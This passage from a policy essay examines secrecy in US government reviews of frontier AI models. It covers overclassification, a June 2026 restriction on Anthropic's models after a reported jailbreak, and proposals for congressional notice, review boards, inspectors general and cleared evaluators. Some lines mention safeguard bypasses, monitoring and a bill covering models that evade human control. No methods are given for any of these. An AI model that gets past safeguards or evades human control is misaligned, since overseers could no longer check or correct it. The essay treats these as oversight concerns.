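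The audit is better evidence because the auditors examined actual records. It began after a historian noticed that documents he had copied years earlier had disappeared from the open shelves, as Reason's *Open Secrets* (2006) recounts. But these records are hardly typical, because agencies had released them and then taken them back. The appeals panel's cases aren't typical either, since people appeal about documents they think the government should release. The National Security Archive considers it impossible to measure overclassification across the system. The evidence supports the claim that overclassification is common much better than it supports any percentage.

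Officials' incentives make it plausible that needless classification is common. Goitein points out that officials who fail to protect a secret can face harsh penalties, while nobody has faced serious consequences for classifying something needlessly. A wartime navy report on shark attacks stayed classified until 1958, although it included an article from a 1916 museum magazine. The National Archives' *Information Security Oversight Office Releases FY 2017 Report to the President* (2018) put the classification system's annual cost to the government at more than $18.39 billion.

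Officials can fairly reply that they often have to decide quickly, without knowing what an enemy already has, and that they can release a document later but cannot take back one they have released. Haave agreed that overclassification was extensive but denied that officials did it to hide things. Some AI tests may also be more dangerous to disclose than the average classified memo. Even so, the agencies now involved in AI have a poor record on classification. For fiscal year 2024, the Information Security Oversight Office examined nine classification guides, which came from the State Department, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the Commerce Department, which restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. The office found eight of the nine deficient.

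### Mistakes that few people could catch

Needless secrecy can also make a government worse at its work. The 9/11 Commission found that overclassification and excessive barriers between agencies kept officials from sharing information, which made it harder to piece together signs of the coming attacks. Under George W. Bush, errors in John Yoo's legal opinions on surveillance went uncorrected until the White House let other lawyers read them.

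Officials sometimes use secrecy to hide mistakes. Goitein quotes a 1947 memo in which the Atomic Energy Commission told staff to classify documents about radiation experiments on people if they might turn public opinion against the work or lead to lawsuits. Executive Order 13526 now forbids this, but an outsider cannot enforce the ban without knowing that the document exists.

Defenders of strict compartments can cite a large leak that occurred after the US government relaxed them. After 2001, agencies shared more files on common networks. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a junior army intelligence analyst, copied some 250,000 diplomatic cables from one of these networks and gave them to WikiLeaks. Wider access helps people catch errors, but it also lets a single leaker or spy take much more. A reasonable compromise for AI would be to let more people see how officials test models, while giving very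 few people access to the weights.

OpenAI, by contrast, published a technical report on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face on 26 August, about six weeks after the incident. According to Protect Democracy, the company explained in the report why its safeguards had failed and what it would change. The changes included tighter limits on internet access, isolated test environments and more monitoring. METR and Redwood Research published their independent reconstruction the same day. Other labs could immediately compare both accounts with their own precautions.

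The government has published nothing comparable about the evidence behind its June directive to Anthropic. OpenAI had more reason to disclose, because Hugging Face already knew that someone had broken in, so the incident could not have stayed quiet for long, and OpenAI had a reputation to repair. OpenAI was also describing a past failure, whereas publishing a government test could spoil it for future use. OpenAI published after six weeks, which gave it time to investigate. Officials could follow the same timetable for a case that is over, and the June restrictions ended on 30 June.

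### Companies that have read the rules

Secrecy also leaves some companies guessing at rules that others know. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September 2026 to publish its review framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort. The groups argued that secrecy entrenches the largest labs, because officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview.

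A company that has read the framework can plan its release dates, security spending and staffing around it. Protect Democracy points out that a business that buys software may not know whether its supplier or a competitor's supplier has early access to a frontier model. When Protect Democracy sued in September, two leading AI companies were reportedly preparing very large public share offerings, and potential investors had to judge the companies' prospects without reading the government's rules for reviewing their next models.

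Officials could answer that they began with the companies most likely to need a review, and that many smaller developers will never build a covered model. Companies outside the review may also save time and money. Reporters have published the main terms, which further reduces the disadvantage of being excluded. There appears to be no public evidence that an excluded company has lost a sale or an investor because of the secrecy.

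The size of the advantage is therefore uncertain, but it is unusually easy to remove. Publishing the rules would give every developer the same information on the same day and, unlike releasing weights or test answers, would give an attacker little or nothing to use.

### Suspicion abroad

Secrecy's effect on other governments is harder to document. Semafor reported in June that European officials were frustrated at depending on Washington for access to Mythos, but they might have been just as frustrated by a published rule that excluded them. Protect Democracy raises the possibility that some countries get special access through favouritism. It offers no evidence of this, but the government's silence makes the suspicion hard to dispel.

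The NSA's role gives foreigners another reason to worry. The agency breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, and a review could give it access to a powerful hacking tool before anyone abroad has seen it. A rival government might assume that the NSA is using this time to prepare attacks, and might speed up its own secret work in response. This is plausible, but no public evidence shows that it has happened.

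Immanuel Kant thought that needing to hide a principle from other states was a sign of injustice. He argued that a large state could not openly adopt a principle of annexing its small neighbours, because they would unite against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a state strong enough to ignore its neighbours could announce the same principle safely, so whether a state can be open about a principle may depend more on its power than on whether the principle is just. China might distrust an American review whatever the published rules said, but allies are easier to reassure, because the United States could give them the rules in confidence even if it refused to publish them.

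### Secrets that worked

The clearest successes of scientific secrecy come from wars that ended long ago. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite might work in a nuclear reactor, and his colleague Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. German physicists then measured impure graphite, wrongly concluded that it was unsuitable and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Fermi's result might have corrected them. Historians can assess the effect only because they have been able to study both sides' records, and they still disagree about how much the secrecy mattered, since Germany never gave its bomb programme anything like American resources.

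Nobody has records like that for AI. If a classified test led a developer to fix a dangerous model before release, the public might notice only a short delay. A faulty test that held up a harmless model would look the same. The public record leaves out some of the best and worst results of secrecy, and the known scandals are not enough to estimate how often each occurs.

Theft is also hard to count. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has ended, but outsiders still can't reliably check the prediction, because a Chinese lab that uses the same training method as an American one may have stolen it or developed it independently.

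## How could classified AI decisions be held to account?

A mistake in a classified AI test would be easier to catch if someone outside the NSA could read the results. Proposals differ on who would see the results, how soon, and whether that reader could stop a decision or only object to it. Deeks, whose proposals are the broadest, wants Congress to pass a framework statute for high-risk AI in national security, modelled on the covert action law. A written presidential finding for AI could make clear who was responsible for each high-risk use. Deeks also wants several agencies to formally review such tools. Patel lists a ban on AI in nuclear command and control among the other proposals in Deeks's book.

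These remedies are for agencies that use AI, while most of the bills in Congress deal with companies that build it. A government decision to restrict a company's model doesn't fit fully into either category, so most of these designs need some adapting.

### Telling Congress within a set time

Deeks points to several laws that require the executive to report to Congress. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, the president has 48 hours to report sending forces into hostilities. The defence secretary also has 48 hours to tell the defence committees about a sensitive cyber operation. A similar deadline for AI decisions would address the late notice that kept most members of the intelligence committees ignorant of the surveillance and interrogation programmes for years, but it would not help members understand what they were told.

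Patel objects that these laws assume separate, identifiable actions, but an AI system that helps battlefield commanders may run continuously. Congress would have to define which of the system's decisions or errors must be reported. The objection matters less for restrictions on commercial models, because each restriction has a date and an official's signature.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give developers up to seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous incidents or abilities, such as stolen weights or a model that evades human control. If a report showed an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, Commerce would have 48 hours to inform ten members of Congress: the four party leaders and six committee chairs. The list leaves out the committees' senior minority members, so if one party controlled both chambers,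 it would hold eight of the ten seats. The Gang of Eight, the congressional group briefed on sensitive intelligence, is split evenly between the parties. The bill also covers only what developers report, so Commerce could shut down a model without telling Congress.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cover such a shutdown. In the version introduced in July, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The secretary would have three days to send the order and the reasons for it to four full committees that handle commerce and judicial matters. The notice would be unclassified as far as practicable, with a classified annex if necessary.

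No official, including the president, could use any other law to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick based the June directive partly on the risk that foreign military intelligence would get Anthropic's models. Officials could argue that this is a different kind of risk and keep sending export letters. A duty to report every restriction, whatever its legal basis, would be harder to avoid.

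Congress has been slow to act. LegiScan (2026) lists one sponsor, a Republican, for the *AI Incident Reporting Act* and three from each party for the *FRONTIER Act*. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. In early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A narrower proposal, described by Brown in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, would have the Pentagon track failures of its own AI.

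| Bill | What it would add | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Notice to ten congressional leaders of dangerous incidents | Sent to a House committee on 25 June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Notice of emergency restrictions, court review, outside evaluators | Sent to House committees on 23 July 2026, since revised |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a model's release | Introduced in the Senate by Adam Schiff |
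| SAFE AI Act | Evaluations and a power to block models | Discussion draft from three House members |
| Defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027 | Pentagon programme for AI incidents, with protected disclosures | Proposed by a House subcommittee for the draft bill |

The sponsors of these bills will probably have to start again when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

### A joint committee with its own engineers

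Deeks suggests a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence, with a subcommittee for national security and a permanent staff that would act as an in-house think tank. Engineers with security clearances on that staff would give members the technical help that Jay Rockefeller lacked in 2003. Congress has employed technical experts before, in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it set up in 1972 and stopped funding in 1995.

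Patel asks whether members and their staff could evaluate information about AI systems even if they received it, and whether they would need case studies or simulations. To evaluate a classified hacking test, staff would need to know how the testers had set up the model. Ideally, they could also have the test rerun with different tools and instructions.

A joint committee might still share the goals of the agencies it oversees, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did. Both parties' concern about competition with China makes this more likely. Congress could reduce the risk by limiting how long members serve on the committee while keeping the expert staff. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the AI Incident Reporting Act would create such a committee.

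### A board that can refuse

Hastings-Woodhouse would give a board the power to stop a government AGI project before it takes a dangerous step. The project would need approval from a supermajority of the board before the main training run, before further training to refine the model, before staff use the model internally, and before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power. Each time, technical staff would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the next step is safe.

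The board would be led by civilians and made up of technical experts. One model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three can belong to the same party. But the Energy Department can reject that board's advice, so Hastings-Woodhouse wants the new board to have powers more like those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which sets binding rules for reactors. The new board would judge only technical safety, leaving diplomacy and strategy to others.

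Such a board would learn of decisions early enough to change them, as the intelligence committees often did not. It would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors have, so it would depend less on briefings. But the public would see little of its work, and a president might dismiss members who refused to go along with a decision. In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

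### Inspectors general

An inspector general can demand an agency's records, issue subpoenas and receive complaints from staff. For a government AGI project, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general with technical expertise, like the ones Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the bank bailout of 2008. Overseers would then rely less on the agency's own account.

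In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general used this kind of access to compare the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign, with the underlying files. He found 17 significant errors or omissions. The secret surveillance court had approved all four applications.

Inspectors mostly find problems after the damage is done, and they depend on the executive they inspect. The defence secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating certain secret matters, although the inspector general must then tell Congress. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. In September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. Patel wants Congress to set minimum staffing levels for internal oversight offices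 and make those offices answer directly to its committees.

Inspectors also need to know where to look. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a channel for technical dissent modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which a three-person panel reviews an employee's objection. The employee could stay anonymous by sending a representative, and could appeal if unsatisfied with the panel's answer.

### Cleared outside evaluators

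Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to hire evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department. The evaluators could see unredacted records and question staff. They would report at least every six months, including on models that the company uses only internally, which would give the government regular information about unreleased models. The company would have to publish a redacted version of each regular report within 30 days. The evaluators would also have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. According to Hashim and colleagues, Trump's task force on super intelligence has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

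The bill would have these evaluators check companies, but it gives them no role in checking the NSA's benchmark or an official's claim about a jailbreak. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026), of the technology policy group Special Competitive Studies Project, proposes using outside evaluators for those checks too. An independent review agency would have 72 hours to check an urgent claim against its existing results from routine testing. It could then impose a temporary restriction, which would lapse unless independent experts validated the claim and the agency explained its decision in writing within 30 days.

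In June, an evaluator could have immediately tried the Amazon researchers' requests on weaker models, as Anthropic did later. An early result like Anthropic's would have given officials a reason to consider a smaller remedy, though it would not have proved the bypass harmless. Rasser suggests a patch and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, and restricted access if someone can bypass the safeguards on a high-risk ability.

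Cleared evaluators would still need the government's cooperation. JASON, a group of independent scientists, has advised the government on classified questions since 1960. In 2019 the Pentagon abruptly ended JASON's main contract, and the group survived because another agency supported it. Rasser proposes accrediting several competing evaluators, which would make it harder for officials to silence criticism by dropping one.

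### An advocate in a closed court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court used to hear almost only from government lawyers. In 2015, after the Snowden leaks, Congress told it to appoint an outside adviser in cases that raise a new or significant legal question, unless the judge considers this inappropriate. The advisers have security clearances and can argue for privacy or explain technology. In 2018, after hearing from advisers, the court found that the FBI's rules for searching intercepted messages for information about Americans were inadequate. The FBI changed the rules after the government's appeal failed.

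Congress could create the same role for disputes about AI models. If a developer challenged an NSA finding, the developer's lawyers might not be allowed to read the test results, but a cleared advocate could read them and question the NSA's methods before a judge. The advocate would work best with a technical expert, since a lawyer alone might miss a badly designed test.

An advocate can help only when a case reaches a court and the judge asks for help. The surveillance court appointed none for the Page applications. Under present export law, most AI decisions would not reach a judge. The FRONTIER Act's July text would let a federal court in Washington overturn a final emergency order that was arbitrary or unlawful, but would allow only constitutional challenges to the provisional order that comes first. It does not provide for an advocate, but it would entitle the developer to a hearing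 within the Commerce Department and to all the information behind the order, with no stated exception for classified evidence. Officials would probably resist disclosing classified evidence to the developer, and an advocate could be a workable compromise.

### Public summaries and end dates

Deeks calls for "radical transparency" about how agencies intend to use AI, including why the military wants it for a particular purpose and how it tests the data. Patel is not optimistic that agencies will provide more than boilerplate, but points out that surveillance agencies have released much more than outsiders once thought possible. Congress requires officials to review the surveillance court's significant opinions for declassification, and in 2024 it set a 180-day deadline. The government also publishes how many foreigners it targets under its main warrantless surveillance programme, nearly 300,000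 in 2024.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, applies the same idea to the review of frontier models. Officials would publish yearly figures on how many models they had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. If a review led to a restriction, they would promptly announce it and give a reason. De Mooy also wants the types of ability that trigger a review to be public. Export law provides a good precedent, because for decades the government told companies what strength of encryption needed a licence while keeping its methods of assessment classified. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* also recommends public criteria, along with a notice period and an appeal process.

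De Mooy would add consequences for officials who failed to report. They would have to notify an inspector general or Congress. If they kept failing to report, the review programme would expire unless Congress renewed it. The Justice Department's promised reports on the state secrets privilege had no such safeguard, and they soon stopped. De Mooy's public log could also cover waivers under NSPM-11, which agency heads report only to two White House advisers.

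Officials could tie declassification to events instead of the usual ten-year default. They might release benchmark questions when they retire the test, and the evidence for a restriction 90 days after the restriction ends. The agency would still write its own summaries, which could mislead, as the CIA's testimony about its interrogations did. An inspector general who had read the full file could certify that each summary was fair.

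### Published rules in Europe and Britain

The EU has put its powers over general-purpose AI models in a public law. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require information from a developer, but must state the legal basis and purpose of its request. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model if that information is insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Developers that refuse can be fined, but they can challenge the fine in court.

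The public can know exactly how the EU may examine a model but might not learn what it found, because the law requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. RUSI adds that the EU's code of practice does not define the "appropriate access" that companies should give outside evaluators, and that labs are reluctant to open their models to a regulator.

The AI Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a European intelligence service bought a commercial model and adapted it for spying, the Act would still cover the developer's public product but not the service's adapted version. The Act is therefore a useful example of how to review companies' products, but it offers little help with secret state use.

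Britain's AI Security Institute has no comparable legal powers and tests models by agreement with developers. In 2024 it announced that it would publish selected results, withhold information that was sensitive for commercial or security reasons, and keep its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests. Later that year it and its American counterpart published joint reports on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. These reports show that a government can report on a model's dangerous abilities without publishing the test. But the institute decides what to release, so the public may never see an unfavourable result.

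### The June restrictions with a 48-hour deadline

Suppose a notification law had been in force when Commerce restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. Commerce would have had to notify the full commerce and intelligence committees within 48 hours of the restriction and publish a summary within seven days, and to do both again whenever it changed the restriction. Officials would have had to release the evidence 90 days after the restriction ended, without details that would help an attacker.

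| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the law would have added |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 12 June | Commerce sent its letter at 5:21 pm, and Anthropic announced the shutdown | Nothing yet |
| Sunday 14 June | Congress still had no full explanation | By 5:21 pm, the committees have the letter, the written evidence and the names of those who evaluated it |
| Friday 19 June | Four House members had sent Commerce 12 questions the day before | The public learns the legal basis, the type of danger and what would end the restriction |
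| Friday 26 June | Commerce let listed organisations use Mythos 5, and reporters obtained the letter | The committees get the list by 28 June, and the public gets the selection criteria by 3 July |
| Tuesday 30 June | Commerce lifted the controls | The committees see Anthropic's exact commitments by 2 July, and the public reads a summary by 7 July |
| Monday 28 September | The government had published no comparable account of its evidence | The public can read the evidence, with attack details removed |

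The committees would have gained most on the Sunday. Officials would have had to put in writing the evidence that, by Anthropic's account, they had given only orally. Members could have learned whether the main concern was the Amazon jailbreak or a partner's links to China. A committee engineer could have asked on Monday whether anyone had tested weaker models. The answers might have shortened the shutdown or convinced members that it was necessary.

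Customers would have had to wait until 19 June for an official explanation. A foreign bank that had lost access would then have known whether to expect a quick repair or a long dispute. A week is a long time for a business to go without its software, but a shorter deadline might force officials to explain a threat before they understood it.

If Commerce had used its emergency powers under the FRONTIER Act's July text, the committees would have had the order by Monday 15 June. Commerce could have kept a provisional order in force until 27 July without publishing it. The first document it would have had to publish was its reasons for partly lifting the restriction on 26 June. If a provisional order expired, the public might never receive an official account. Congress could fix this by requiring Commerce to publish provisional orders as well.

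### Leaks, delay and capture

Fear of leaks, the usual objection to telling more legislators, is a weak reason to hide a restriction that is already in effect, because the company knows about it and customers have probably noticed. Officials could put attack details in a classified annex that members read in a secure room. Leaks matter more before officials act, or when a lab has privately reported progress in code-breaking. In those cases, Congress could let officials tell a smaller group first, then the full committees on a fixed date a few days later.

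Requiring a board's approval could delay the response to an emergency, and criminals could be using a model to attack hospitals while the members were still assembling. Delay is a weak objection to Rasser's plan and the FRONTIER Act, because both let officials act first and justify themselves later. Hastings-Woodhouse's board would mainly delay the government's own development of more powerful AI. People who fear losing a race with China will object to that delay, but those who fear losing control of the AI will see it as the board's purpose.

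Companies could also gain influence over the people who judge them, though Rasser argues that they already have too much. The June shutdown began after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took his researchers' findings about Anthropic's models to the treasury secretary, and officials then settled the matter in private. Rasser thinks a new agency would carry "strictly less" risk of capture than this process.

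That is too confident, because companies would have more to gain from influencing an agency with permanent legal powers. But Rasser's safeguards would at least make capture easier to notice. The agency would have to publish unclassified findings, its leaders would serve fixed terms, and Congress would fund it directly. Rasser cites an estimate that the Commerce Department's testing centre needs about $84 million a year, and an agency with much less might depend on the labs for expertise. The FRONTIER Act is weaker against capture because companies would hire their own evaluators, although Commerce could revoke an evaluator's licence.

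### When a president refuses

Presidents of both parties have claimed that the Constitution lets them withhold information Congress has required by law. When George W. Bush renewed the Patriot Act in 2006, he signed a statement reserving the power to withhold information that could harm national security. In 2014 Barack Obama exchanged five Taliban prisoners at Guantánamo Bay for a captured American soldier without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. Congress's auditors concluded that the Pentagon had acted illegally, but nobody was punished.

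A president would have a weaker claim over commercial AI than over a military operation that used AI or the identity of a spy who had supplied evidence about a model. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Truman could not seize private steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Congress could pass separate laws for commercial AI, military operations and intelligence sources, so that a dispute over military secrets would not stop notices about commercial models.

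It could also make a restriction lapse automatically if Commerce missed the deadline for telling Congress. The company could then restore access to its model without first asking a judge to make the president hand over information, and officials who wanted to keep the restriction would have a strong reason to report on time. Rasser proposes something similar for missed review deadlines.
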